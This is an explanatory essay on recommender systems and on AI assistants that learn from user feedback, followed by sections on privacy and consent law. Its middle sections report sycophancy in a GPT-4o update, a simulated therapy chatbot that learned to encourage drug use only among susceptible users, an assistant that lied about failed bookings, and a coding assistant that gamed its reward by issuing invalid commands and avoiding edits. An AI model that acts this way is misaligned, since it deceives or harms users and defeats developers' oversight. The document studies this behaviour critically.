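In spring 2019, Holtz and colleagues ran an experiment on 852,937 paying Spotify users in 17 countries who had never played a podcast on the service. For two weeks, each user saw ten podcasts on a shelf near the top of the home screen. One group saw podcasts that a model had selected based mainly on their music listening. The other saw the podcasts most popular with people of their age, gender and country.

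| | Effect of personalization |
|---|---|
| Podcast streams per user | +28.90% |
| Variety of categories per listener | −11.51% |
| Differences between listeners | +5.96% |

Personalization got more people to try podcasts, and their listening was narrower and less like other people's. Average streams per user rose from 0.077 to about 0.1, a large percentage increase from a low base. Variety was measured only among people who played at least one podcast. Because personalization drew in people who would otherwise have played none, the listeners in the two groups were not alike. But when the team estimated the effect on people who would have listened with or without personalization, their variety fell too.

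The effect was not limited to the shelf. Streams from other parts of the app, such as search and the user's library, rose by 10.47%, and their variety fell by 3.31%. Holtz and colleagues see this as a sign that recommendations may affect preferences. Another, simpler explanation is that the shelf disappeared once someone had played a podcast, so people who wanted the next episode had to find it some other way.

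The data from the following weeks also suggest that preferences had changed little. Once the experiment ended, the differences between the groups shrank quickly, and some disappeared. Spotify gave everyone the personalized shelf in late May, which makes the later weeks less informative.

Findings differ on whether recommenders narrow what people consume. In a 2019 field experiment by Lee and Hosanagar, recommendations left individuals' variety unchanged or slightly higher, but reduced the variety across all users. For example, if four people who each consumed a different item all switch to the same two items, each person's variety rises from one item to two while the group's falls from four to two. Holtz and colleagues think the results differ because the studies used different algorithms, settings and measures of variety.

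Researchers can ask people directly about their political opinions. Liu and colleagues built a website that looked like YouTube and filled it with real YouTube videos about gun control or the minimum wage. In their first three studies, each participant watched an assigned video and then chose what to watch next from four recommendations, for up to five videos in total. For half of the participants, two of the four recommendations took the same side as the video they had just watched, and for the other half, three did. Sessions lasted 23 minutes on average. Participants answered questions about the policy a week before the session and again immediately afterwards.

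The slanted recommendations changed what people watched. Liberal videos rose by 6 percentage points as a share of what liberals chose, and fell by 12 points as a share of what conservatives chose. But people choosing at random would have shifted by about 12 points because of what was on offer, so the mix of videos could explain these shifts without any change in preference.

Opinions changed very little. The studies could reliably detect effects as small as 0.02 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), and most comparisons found no effect. The two exceptions were in the third study, where slanted recommendations shifted conservatives by 0.03 and moderates who had started with a conservative video by 0.05, both towards the conservative side.

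Among moderates who got slanted recommendations after their first video, those who started with a conservative video ended up with slightly more conservative opinions than those who started with a liberal one. There was no discernible difference among moderates who got balanced recommendations. This weakly suggests that a slanted feed can preserve or build on a first impression.

In a fourth study, participants could not choose what to watch. They saw either a series of videos that grew more extreme or one that stayed at the same level, and the growing extremity had no detectable effect on their opinions. The team recruited 8,883 people across the four studies.

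Changing people's real feeds has given similar results. Liu and colleagues describe an experiment in which Haroon and colleagues nudged more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users towards balanced news over a longer period. The users watched more of it, but their attitudes didn't detectably change. Large studies on Facebook during the 2020 US election, published in 2023, also found that changing people's feeds had limited effects on their attitudes.

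The Spotify and YouTube experiments, however, ran only half of the loop. Holtz and colleagues selected the podcasts in advance, so users' choices did not change what the shelf offered. The imitation YouTube site based recommendations on the last video but never learned from the participants. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) covers the rest of the loop, with simulations and with experiments in which hundreds of people used rankings that changed in response to their activity. The study found that both engagement rewards and personalization increased extremism and polarization. A loop like this could promote extreme posts without changing anyone's mind, because a post with a few extra clicks moves up the ranking, where more people see and click on it. A change in the rankings therefore does not show whether the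 participants would have held different opinions a month later.

### Days of evidence and years of exposure

An effect that is too small to detect in one session could still add up. Suppose each session with a slanted feed moves a person's opinion by 0.001 on the scale from 0 to 1. That is a twentieth of the smallest effect that the YouTube studies could reliably detect. The total after many sessions depends on how much of the accumulated shift fades from one session to the next, just as the passenger's tolerance for close following depended on recovery between rides. If a share *r* fades each time, then:

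new shift = (1 − *r*) × old shift + 0.001

The shift stops growing when it reaches 0.001 / *r*.

| Share that fades between sessions | Shift after 300 sessions | Final shift |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | Keeps growing |
| 0.5% | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 5% | 0.02 | 0.02 |

A shift of 0.30 would take someone from the middle of the scale most of the way to one end, while a shift of 0.02 would hardly matter. A 23-minute study can't distinguish these people, because each has moved by the same 0.001 after one session.

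Averages can also hide large effects on a few people. If a slanted feed moved 1% of viewers by half the scale and didn't affect anyone else, the average would change by only 0.005. Liu and colleagues say they cannot rule out a small, highly susceptible group, and they found it hard to recruit even the participants they had. Their results also come from only two policy questions, on which many people already have opinions. People may be easier to persuade about something they have never thought about, such as a new vaccine.

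Other effects take time or depend on other people. Video makers notice what gets recommended and produce more of it, but an experiment that uses existing videos keeps the supply fixed. Participants have also already seen years of recommendations. If a slanted feed had already had most of its effect on them, another 23 minutes would add little.

The null results still count against strong claims. In 2018 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci wrote that YouTube might be one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the century, because its recommendations kept leading people to more extreme videos. If a slanted or increasingly extreme series of videos had a powerful effect on most viewers, some of it should have shown up in these experiments. Short exposures are often enough to detect persuasion. Liu and colleagues reviewed a decade of experiments in the journal *PNAS* in which people saw something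 and then reported their opinions or made decisions. The median exposure was 101 seconds, and many of the studies found strong effects. Their own method was also sensitive enough to pick up the influence of the first video. (YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019, so its earlier recommendations may have been worse, but the team deliberately made theirs more slanted than YouTube's current ones.)

The remaining plausible effects are a slow change in many people or a large change in a few. Small shifts can add up to a large one only if most of each shift lasts until the next session. The Spotify users' new listening habits mostly faded soon after the experiment, but they had used the personalized shelf for two weeks at most, and listening habits may fade faster than political beliefs.

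## Assistants trained on their users' conversations

People who use an AI assistant often write down what was wrong with an answer. Developers can therefore learn more from a conversation than from a click in a recommender system, where they have to infer why the person clicked. They still have to interpret the conversation, because most people write a follow-up to get a better answer, not to train the assistant.

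### How a conversation becomes training data

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) sorts the implicit feedback in users' messages into praise and four kinds of complaint. A user may rephrase the request, point out a mistake, point it out and correct it, or ask for something the answer left out. In the roughly 100 conversations the team labelled by hand, more than half of the later messages contained feedback, and praise was rare.

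Assistants can also learn from what users do with an answer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company Cursor measures whether the code its coding assistant writes stays in the user's project. It is harder to learn from a user who leaves without replying, because they may have found the answer or given up.

A common next step is to have a language model read each follow-up and label the earlier answer as good or bad, but this adds new errors. When Liu, Zhang and Choi gave whole conversations to GPT-4o-mini, it found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none.

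### Re-scoring an answer in hindsight

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, do without the label. Their method relies on the fact that a language model can often give a better answer once it has seen the user's complaint. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and give each possible next token a probability. The method works like this:

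1. The model answers a request, and the software records the probability of each token in the answer.
2. The user sends a follow-up.
3. The software gives the same model the original request again, with the follow-up attached as a future message to take into account. The model doesn't write a new answer. The software only calculates how probable each token of the old answer would now have been.
4. Each token gets a score, the logarithm of its probability with the follow-up divided by its probability without it.
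5. Training makes tokens with positive scores more likely in response to the original request alone, and tokens with negative scores less likely.

Suppose a user asks for an email to a colleague, the draft begins with "Hey", and the user then asks for something more formal. If the model gave "Hey" a probability of 0.40 at first and 0.04 with the follow-up in its context, the word's score is ln(0.04/0.40), or about −2.3. A neutral word whose probability rose from 0.50 to 0.60 would score about +0.2. The model therefore learns which words caused the complaint, whereas a thumbs-down would count against the whole email.

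In the team's email example, "Hey", "Quick" and "Just" got strongly negative scores. When the follow-up was an unrelated sum, nearly all the scores were close to zero, so the model learned almost nothing from it. But a change of subject occasionally produced slightly positive scores, which is a mild version of mistaking a taxi passenger's silence for approval.

The team also worked out what the method optimizes. Under idealized assumptions about how users respond, the score of a whole answer is:

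log [π(*y* | *x*, *o*) / π(*y* | *x*)] = *r*(*x*, *y*) − log *Z*(*x*, *y*)

Here *x* is the conversation so far, *y* the answer, *o* the follow-up and π the model's probability. The term *r* is how much this user values the answer, which nobody observes directly, and *Z* is a normalizing term. In effect, training aims to satisfy the person in the conversation, which is a good aim as long as that person can tell a good answer from a bad one.

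Kleine Buening and colleagues trained models on 14,000 real conversations with older ChatGPT models, which contained about 50,000 follow-ups. The table shows test scores before and after training for two versions of the open model Qwen3, one with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and one with 4 billion.

| | Larger model | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| General requests | 49.3 → 51.9 | 37.9 → 46.1 |
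| Following exact instructions | 83.9 → 85.0 | 81.9 → 83.2 |
| Hard maths and coding | 14.0 → 15.5 | 9.0 → 7.8 |
| Creative writing | 13.7 → 16.2 | 8.0 → 7.9 |
| Knowledge | 62.5 → 63.3 | 58.1 → 58.0 |

The gains did not come from imitating the old answers. When the team trained the smaller model only to imitate them, its score on general requests fell from 37.9 to 18.9. However, other researchers had already selected these conversations for signs of feedback, keeping about 3% of a much larger collection. When the team trained the larger model on a random sample of the same size instead, its gain on general requests shrank from 2.6 points to 1.4, and its score for maths and coding fell slightly.

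### Short questions and detailed requests

Liu, Zhang and Choi had less success. They took answers that users had complained about and had GPT-4o-mini write new ones, either from the original request and the complaint or from the request alone. They then trained two small models, Vicuna and Mistral, to imitate the new answers.

On a test of 80 short questions, seeing the complaints helped in three of four comparisons. Vicuna's score, for example, rose from 6.38 to 6.86. But on WildBench, a test of longer, more detailed requests from real users, seeing them lowered scores in all four. Vicuna fell from 28.0 to 23.4 and Mistral from 51.7 to 31.8. One explanation the team offers is that users already state what they want in a detailed request, so a model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes may follow it less closely.

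*DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) raised WildBench scores by training models on users' complaints. In its data, 12% of conversations contained dissatisfaction and only 5% satisfaction. The method used each answer that had disappointed a user as an example of what to avoid. The better example was a fresh answer that the model wrote after seeing the complaint, and the model wrote new ones for each round of training. A model with 7 billion parameters rose from 48.7 to 51.7. The same model fell to 37.9 after two rounds of a rival method that imitated answers users had liked.

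Praise may be a poor guide partly because people praise the wrong things. Liu, Zhang and Choi found that users often praised a model for going along with requests it should have refused.

On another test, Wang and colleagues' model won 46.6% of comparisons, up from 37.7%. Adjusted for answer length, its share rose only from 39.7% to 42.7%, so much of the improvement probably came from longer answers. The three projects also used different models, labels and training methods, so it is hard to say why complaints helped on WildBench in one and hurt in another. In all three, the people who had complained never tried the retrained model.

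### Thanks for a failed task

These projects trained their models for one or a few rounds. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) studied what happens when a model keeps learning every night, in some cases for a year. A very small model (0.6 billion parameters) shopped in an online store for simulated users by day. At night it trained on the attempts a judge had accepted.

When the judge had access to the true outcome, the model's test score rose from 13 to 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed there. When the model judged its own work, its score averaged 55 after a week but fell to 27 after two. Kongsilp then tried a separate, fixed model that read the users' reactions. With simulated users who were sometimes polite about failures, three of five runs collapsed on the first day. Each of those three runs had learned from between one and three messages in which the shopper warmly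 thanked the assistant for trying and then left with nothing.

An improved reader first checked whether the reaction was a clear verdict on the result. Four of its five runs were close to the ideal after two weeks, with scores of 53 to 60. But clear verdicts were rare, leaving only about two lessons a day, and the scores of those four runs fell to between 9 and 22 by day 60. Nearly all of the lessons were correct, and Kongsilp doesn't know why the scores fell.

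Reading users' reactions carefully could not help when the users were mistaken. In a customer-service test, simulated customers could not see whether the assistant had changed their booking in the database. The reader interpreted their thanks correctly, but 80% of the conversations it accepted were failures. After learning from the accepted conversations, a model with 1.7 billion parameters completed 4% of the test tasks, down from 23%. Its completion rate also fell, to 13%, when it learned only from true successes, so mistaken thanks explain only part of the decline.

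These models were tiny, and in the shop they mostly learned to complete the purchase. A larger model might be less affected by a few bad training examples. But a user who thanks an assistant for a wrong tax calculation creates a false label regardless of the model's size.

### Memory and training

An assistant's memory works without any training. Software stores notes or summaries of earlier conversations and adds them to the model's input in later ones. The model doesn't change, and deleting a note removes its effect on later answers. Once a developer has trained a shared model on users' conversations, there is no simple way to remove the effect of one conversation.

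An assistant with memory would write formal drafts from then on for the user who wanted a formal email. Shared training would make everyone's drafts very slightly more formal, including those of people who like to open with "Hey". If other users complained that their drafts were stiff, the effects would partly cancel out, and neither group would get quite what it wanted.

A developer could also train a separate copy of the model for each user. Kleine Buening and colleagues tried this with simulated users, including one who liked short, casual answers. After 50 follow-ups, the trained model's answers suited this user better than the original model's in over 85% of comparisons. After 200, the figure was over 95%. When the researchers reversed a user's preferences after 250 follow-ups, the model's answers soon changed to match. This helps people whose needs have changed, but the model would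 adapt just as readily to a change in preferences that it had caused.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

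OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. OpenAI believes adding a signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, together with other changes that had each looked beneficial alone, weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' clicks give them 0.5 and 0.9. If clicks have a weight of *w* and the main signal has the rest, the totals are:

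honest answer: 0.8(1 − *w*) + 0.5*w* = 0.8 − 0.3*w*

flattering answer: 0.6(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w* = 0.6 + 0.3*w*

The honest answer scores higher until *w* reaches one third, after which the flattering one does. A team could therefore raise the weight of the clicks several times without seeing a problem, and then reverse the model's behaviour with one more small increase.

OpenAI's tests before the release looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it, but some expert testers felt that something was slightly off. OpenAI released the update because of the users' reactions and later called this the wrong decision. The user trial was very unlikely to reveal the problem, because it measured how much people liked the answers, and they liked flattering ones.

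In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the problem, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead. That should help with flattery that users eventually tire of, but optimizing for long-term satisfaction can also reward a system for making its users easier to please, as in the recommender simulations.

### Learning whom to mislead

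The GPT-4o update flattered people widely enough for OpenAI to notice within days. A model that misled only a few users would be harder to catch. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted by something harmful, such as drugs. Most rewarded sensible advice, but a few rewarded encouragement to give in. Even when these few were only 2% of users, the model learned to recognize them from their descriptions and encouraged them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

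The arithmetic explains why so small a group is enough. Suppose users reward the answer they like with 0.8 and the other with 0.2.

| | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Sensible advice for everyone | 0.788 |
| Encouragement for everyone | 0.212 |
| Encouragement only for the susceptible 2% | 0.800 |

Targeting adds only 0.012 to the average, but the reward does not penalize it. The targeting model also scored the same as the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, because nothing in those tests triggered the behaviour.

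Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Adding safety examples to the training data helped little, even when they made up three quarters of it. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the data worked better, but not in every setting. In one setting, the assistant had learned to tell users that their flight was booked when the booking tool had failed. After training on the filtered data, it stopped lying but learned to talk users out of the trip, for example by casting doubt on the weather in New York.

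The team designed these users, and nobody knows how many real people would reward an assistant in the same way. But a real product provides evidence that models learn to exploit gaps in rewards based on users' behaviour. Cursor retrains its coding assistant on live use and can release a new version as often as every five hours. In a trial, users kept 2.28% more of the assistant's edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. Jackson and colleagues also report two ways the assistant gamed its reward.

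Cursor had been discarding examples in which the assistant issued an invalid command. The assistant learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which spared it the penalty for failing. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures. Later, the assistant began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. The engineers saw from monitoring that it was making fewer and fewer edits, and changed the reward.

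Jackson and colleagues argue that gaming is less likely to succeed with real users, because they have work to do and notice when it isn't done. This is plausible for code, but people who want to hear that they were right in a family quarrel are less likely to notice a problem.

### What agreement does to users

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an assistant that either tended to take their side or did not. On seven-point scales, those who talked to the sycophantic assistant felt 1.04 points more in the right and were 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship. The differences were larger, at 2.04 and 1.45 points, among another 804 people who read an answer about an imaginary conflict.

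In both experiments, people rated the sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality and were more willing to use that assistant again. A developer who trained on those ratings would reward the answers that made people less willing to apologize. The final version, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026), adds a third experiment, for a total of 2,405 people. It also reports that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did.

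Some of the difference may have come from the other assistant. In the experiment with imaginary conflicts, it agreed with the human consensus that the user was wrong, which may have made people humbler. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) used a neutral assistant for comparison, which neither agreed nor disagreed. In that experiment, with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic assistant about a conflict did not make users blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less.

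The same team followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Most of them had 12 conversations about personal decisions with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, and a control group had none. People usually preferred to take personal problems to friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic assistant than with the neutral one. Users of the sycophantic assistant were also less satisfied with their contact with other people (5.51 against 5.70), although they spent as much time on it. Both effects are small, about a fifth of a standard deviation. The researchers had chosen topics on which flattery was likely to matter, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship, so the effects of everyday use could be even smaller. The study was also too short to show whether the effects would grow or level off.

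In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three styles without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic assistant. Those who did were more likely than the others to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. This shows that many people like agreement, but not that talking to an agreeable assistant makes them want more of it. The closest evidence for that comes from the three-week study, where people felt increasingly understood by the sycophantic assistant, and this feeling grew faster than with the neutral one. The assistant kept no memory of earlier conversations, so the feeling didn't grow because the assistant was learning more about them.

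Repeated use seems to matter more than memory in making people feel close to an assistant, at least within a week. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, reports a trial in which 992 people discussed relationships with an assistant every day for five days. One version of the assistant received summaries of the earlier conversations, another received a profile based on a questionnaire, and a third had no personal information. People felt closer to the assistant each day and became more willing to take its advice. Closeness grew at about the same rate in all three groups. Everyone in the trial talked to an assistant, so some of the change may have come from answering the same questions every day.

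Memory seemed to lead people to reveal more about themselves, although they did not report sharing more. The number of personal details in their messages rose by about 0.25 a day with the version that had summaries and by 0.16 with the version that had no information. An assistant with memory may therefore collect more material for its notes and, if the developer uses the conversations, for training.

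### What developers do about it

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would test for sycophancy before each release. It also committed to blocking a release over problems with a model's personality or honesty, even when trials with users looked good. These changes deal directly with what went wrong in April 2025, but general tests would probably miss a model that behaved badly with only a few people. To find such a model, Williams and colleagues suggest inspecting suspicious answers from the training conversations. Only the developer can do that, because outside testers don't have the conversations.

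OpenAI also promised users more control, including a choice of personalities, which could help people who dislike flattery. But when Ibrahim and colleagues offered people a choice, most picked the flattering option. The team concludes that developers will have to change the models themselves.

OpenAI's published Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized it around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation and honesty and transparency also on the list. Under the spec, models should serve what people value and ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest sign of it, which makes thumbs-up clicks weaker evidence. OpenAI can test its models against the spec. The version in force in April 2025 already discouraged sycophancy, but OpenAI's pre-release checks didn't test for it.

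## What consent can and cannot cover

A company that learns from its customers' reactions can usually point out that they accepted its terms. How far that acceptance counts as consent depends on whether the company disclosed what it does with the data, whether customers understood it, whether they had a real choice, and whether they can withdraw later. A service may do better on some of these than on others. Waymo's taxis and the main AI assistants are good test cases because their terms are public.

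### What Waymo tells its riders

Waymo's policy of August 25, 2026 is fairly open about what the company records. Cabin cameras film during trips, while cabin microphones record only during support calls or when a rider turns them on. The policy is vaguer about how Waymo uses the data. It says Waymo may use it to "develop and improve products and services", which would cover both an employee checking the seats for stains and a model learning from passengers' reactions. The policy does not mention training models on cabin video. It also sets no fixed date for deleting the video, and it lists product improvement as one reason for keeping data.

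The company disclosed more in a 2025 statement to Gizmodo. It said it used the data to train models for safety, among other purposes such as finding lost items and checking that riders follow the rules. It also said its machine-learning systems were not designed to identify individuals. People who followed the news could therefore have learned about the training more easily than those who read the policy.

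Riders know when they are using the in-car voice assistant because it stays inactive until they engage it, according to Waymo's *Say hi to new Ojai in-car experience* (2026). The camera operates without any such action by the rider. Neuman (2026) reports in *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns* that police in San Mateo, California, detained two 15-year-olds after Waymo's systems detected their behaviour and the company disabled the car. Irina Raicu, an ethicist who has used the service, told Neuman that being in a car without another person makes it feel private. Alessandro Acquisti, who studies privacy at MIT, doubted that passengers fully learn how the company will use the data.

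The security expert Bruce Schneier was less worried about cameras in self-driving taxis, and compared them to a taxi driver's glance in the rear-view mirror. The comparison works well when the cameras are used to check for damage such as slashed seats. But a driver who notices that a passenger is frightened slows down and soon forgets about it, whereas a recording of that passenger can be used to train thousands of other cars.

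Better wording in a privacy policy would help only the people who read it. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that people rarely read privacy policies, often misunderstand them and would need hundreds of hours to read all the ones that apply to them. Riders would learn more from a sentence on the seat screen, such as "We use cabin video to learn how passengers react to our driving", than from another page in the policy.

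### The opt-out Waymo said it was developing

In April 2025 the researcher Jane Manchun Wong found an unreleased privacy page in Waymo's app. TechSpot reported that the page had a switch that let riders stop Waymo and its affiliates from using their personal information, including interior camera data linked to their identity, to train generative AI. The page also mentioned sharing data for personalized ads. Waymo replied that this was placeholder text and that it had no plans to use the camera data for targeted ads, but confirmed that it was developing a way for riders to opt out of AI training.

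Waymo added that the feature would not change its privacy policy. The company apparently thought that the policy already allowed the training and that the switch would be a concession.

Sixteen months later, the August 2026 policy still listed no such switch. Riders can edit or delete their accounts, limit location tracking and refuse cookies. Americans in some states can also ask Waymo to show, correct or delete their data. According to Waymo's *Do not sell or share my data*, one setting in the app only stops the company from giving personal information to third parties for tailoring ads and offers. Its name could easily lead riders to believe that it also stops the training. Waymo may have added a training switch without mentioning it in the policy, but riders would then have to find it by chance.

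For now, the surest way for an American rider to refuse is not to ride. Riders have a real choice in a city with buses and human taxi drivers. They would have less of a choice if driverless taxis replaced those alternatives, or if they could not drive and had no other way to get to work.

### Choices in AI assistants

Most assistants offer more choice than Waymo does. King and colleagues examined 28 documents from six American developers and found that all six appeared to train on consumers' chats by default. They had to read six documents just to work out OpenAI's practices. The table's entries for Gemini, Copilot and Nova, and most of those for Meta AI, describe the policies as of May 2025.

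| Assistant | Training on consumer chats | How to refuse | Other details |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | On by default | A setting, or temporary chats | Rating an answer can release the whole conversation |
| Claude | Depends on a setting that users must confirm | The setting, or incognito chats | Flagged chats can train safety models |
| Gemini (Google) | On by default | Possible, but the policy gave no clear route | Google keeps chats its reviewers have read for three years |
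| Copilot (Microsoft) | On by default | A setting | Excludes signed-in users under 18 and the contents of uploaded files |
| Meta AI | On by default | No clear opt-out in 2025; private mode since | Meta also trains on posts and photos |
| Nova (Amazon) | On, according to a notice in the chat window | Not specified | The written policy did not mention AI training |

Businesses usually get the opposite default. OpenAI, for example, does not train on data from its business products unless the customer opts in. King and colleagues call this a two-tiered system. Business customers have enough money at stake to demand changes and lawyers to read the contracts, so their terms may roughly indicate what consumers would ask for if they could bargain.

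Users who never open the settings get the default. Until it changed its policy in 2025, Anthropic trained on consumer chats only if users opted in. The new terms at least required existing users to choose whether to allow training by October 8 if they wanted to keep using Claude. For those who allowed it, Anthropic extended storage to five years. King and colleagues nevertheless count this as a switch to training by default.

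Claude's rule about ratings is much like ChatGPT's. Anthropic says in *Is my data used for model training?* that when a user rates an answer, it stores the whole conversation for up to five years, unlinks it from the user's ID before using it, and may train on it. Someone who clicks thumbs-up under the last answer probably means to praise only that answer, and may have forgotten asking a medical question an hour earlier in the same conversation.

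Training is also only one use of a conversation. Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI* (2026) argues that it now matters more whether conversations shape a system's understanding of a person, and what a company can do with that understanding. Meta, for example, may use conversations with its assistant to personalize content and ads, though it excludes topics such as health, politics and religion when selecting ads. Opting out of training would not stop this personalization. Apple's approach is the most restrictive. Its assistant handles what it can on the user's device, and when it needs a server, it uses the data only to fulfil the request. Axios points out that this privacy also limits how much history Apple can use for personalization.

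### When European law requires consent

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, a company needs one of six legal grounds to process personal data. One is consent, which must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and as easy to withdraw as to give. Another is legitimate interest, which lets a company use data without asking. The company must need the data for a lawful purpose that people's own interests do not outweigh.

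People can object to processing that rests on legitimate interest, but this is weaker than withdrawing consent. Withdrawal needs no explanation. Someone who objects has to give reasons related to their own situation, and the company can continue if it shows compelling grounds that override theirs. (Objections to direct marketing are an exception, because the company must always stop.)

In its policy for Europe, Waymo bases research and product development with data from vehicle cameras and app use on consent "where legally required" and otherwise on legitimate interest. The policy does not say where the law requires consent. Reading data from a rider's phone is probably one case, because separate European rules generally require permission for that unless the service needs the data to work.

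Waymo also lists recordings from vehicle cameras under two other purposes, improving services and testing the vehicles, and does not list consent as a ground for either. A rider could therefore withdraw consent to one use while Waymo continued another that looks much the same. Waymo warns in its policy that it may have other legal grounds for other purposes. The rider would have to object to those uses to stop them. European riders can ask Waymo for more information about how it weighed their interests against its own.

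Stricter rules could apply to sensors that measure bodily reactions. If a taxi recorded a passenger's skin conductance to detect motion sickness, the data would probably count as health data. Companies generally need explicit consent to process such data unless another specific exception applies, and a commercial interest in smoother rides is not one.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, accepted in its Opinion 28/2024 of December 2024 that legitimate interest can justify AI training, within limits. A company has to show that it could not reach the same goal with less personal data, and regulators should consider whether people could reasonably expect the use. The Board said that mentioning the use in a privacy policy is not enough to create that expectation. The expectation test matters for driverless taxis because few passengers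 would expect their posture to become a training label. Letting people opt out without giving a reason can count in the company's favour.

In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court in Cologne applied the same ground, legitimate interest, when it refused to stop Meta from training AI on adults' public posts. Public posts are a relatively easy case, though, because their writers chose to publish them. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR to recognize legitimate interest as a ground for AI development and to give people an unconditional right to object.

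### Manipulation, emotions and driver monitoring

Consent governs what companies may do with data but places few limits on what a system may do to people. The EU's AI Act sets some of those limits. Since February 2, 2025, it has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, with no exception for people who accepted the terms. The ban applies only when the distortion seriously impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm.

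A therapy chatbot that encouraged susceptible users to take drugs, like the one in Williams and colleagues' simulations, might well meet this test. In its February 2025 guidelines, the Commission says the ban can apply to a system that learned manipulative techniques by gaming human feedback, even if its maker did not intend this. But the threshold of significant harm is high. A recommender that gradually narrowed someone's taste in podcasts would almost certainly fall below it. So would a car that made its passenger slightly more tolerant of following other cars closely, unless the gap became dangerous.

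The Act also regulates systems that infer emotions or intentions from biometric data such as faces, voices and heartbeats. Since February 2025 it has banned them in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons, so a haulage company may not use one to detect frustration in its drivers. Using one on taxi passengers, who are not at work, is allowed, but the system counts as high-risk. The duties for high-risk systems, such as risk management and human oversight, were due to apply in August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by the National Law Review in July 2026, reports that an amendment has postponed them to December 2, 2027 for some systems and August 2, 2028 for others. Emotion recognition has the earlier date. A separate duty to tell people that such a system is operating has applied since August 2, 2026.

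It is unclear whether passenger discomfort counts as an emotion in this sense. The Act lists satisfaction as an example of an emotion but excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue. Software that predicts a passenger's satisfaction from their face would probably fall under the rules, while software that detects nausea might not. The rules do not cover an assistant that infers frustration from the wording of a message, because text is not biometric data.

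The EU has gone further for drivers by separating sensing from training. Its General Safety Regulation requires new cars to warn drivers who are drowsy or distracted, and since July 2026 the distraction requirement has covered every new car sold, not just new models. These systems must work in a closed loop, keeping only the data they need for the warning, deleting it immediately after processing, and never making it available to third parties. A camera can therefore detect that a driver has looked away and trigger an alarm, but the carmaker may not collect that system's footage to improve its next model.

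A similar rule for passengers would let a taxi brake more gently for someone who looked frightened, but require it to delete the recording afterwards. The passenger would get the benefit without becoming a source of training data. However, the car could not apply the passenger's preference on the next trip unless it kept a summary, such as "prefers gentle braking", and other passengers would not benefit from what happened. The existing rule also covers only the required warning systems. If a carmaker used the same camera for a separate comfort feature, the GDPR's looser rules would probably apply.

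### Vehicle data in the United States

The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has instead acted against particular companies. It accused General Motors and its subsidiary OnStar of collecting and selling data on drivers' precise locations and driving behaviour, including hard braking and speeding, without their informed consent. Some of the data reached insurers, who used it to set prices. Under an FTC order finalized in January 2026, GM may not give such data to consumer reporting agencies for five years, and for twenty years it must generally get drivers' express consent before collecting it.

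GM presented data collection as a benefit to drivers by promoting its Smart Driver feature as a way for them to assess their own driving. But the worst harm came from selling the data, and the order has much less bearing on a company that keeps its customers' data and trains its own software on it.

California's privacy law has a similar gap. It gives residents the right to see, correct and delete their data and to stop its sale, but, as King and colleagues note, it does not prohibit companies from collecting personal data. It also gives people no general right to refuse to let their data be used for training. Since January 2026, the state's regulations have required companies to assess the risks before they use personal information to train emotion-recognition technology, though companies already doing so have until the end of 2027. Companies make this assessment themselves, without a vote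 by riders.

### Guests, children and passers-by

All these rules work best for the person who opened the account, but other people may ride too. Under terms dated October 2023, Waymo treated guests as bound by its terms because they were riding, and made the account holder responsible for telling them about the privacy policy. Few account holders probably do this. In their guidelines on connected vehicles, European regulators noted that it can be difficult to get consent from passengers who have no relationship with the owner.

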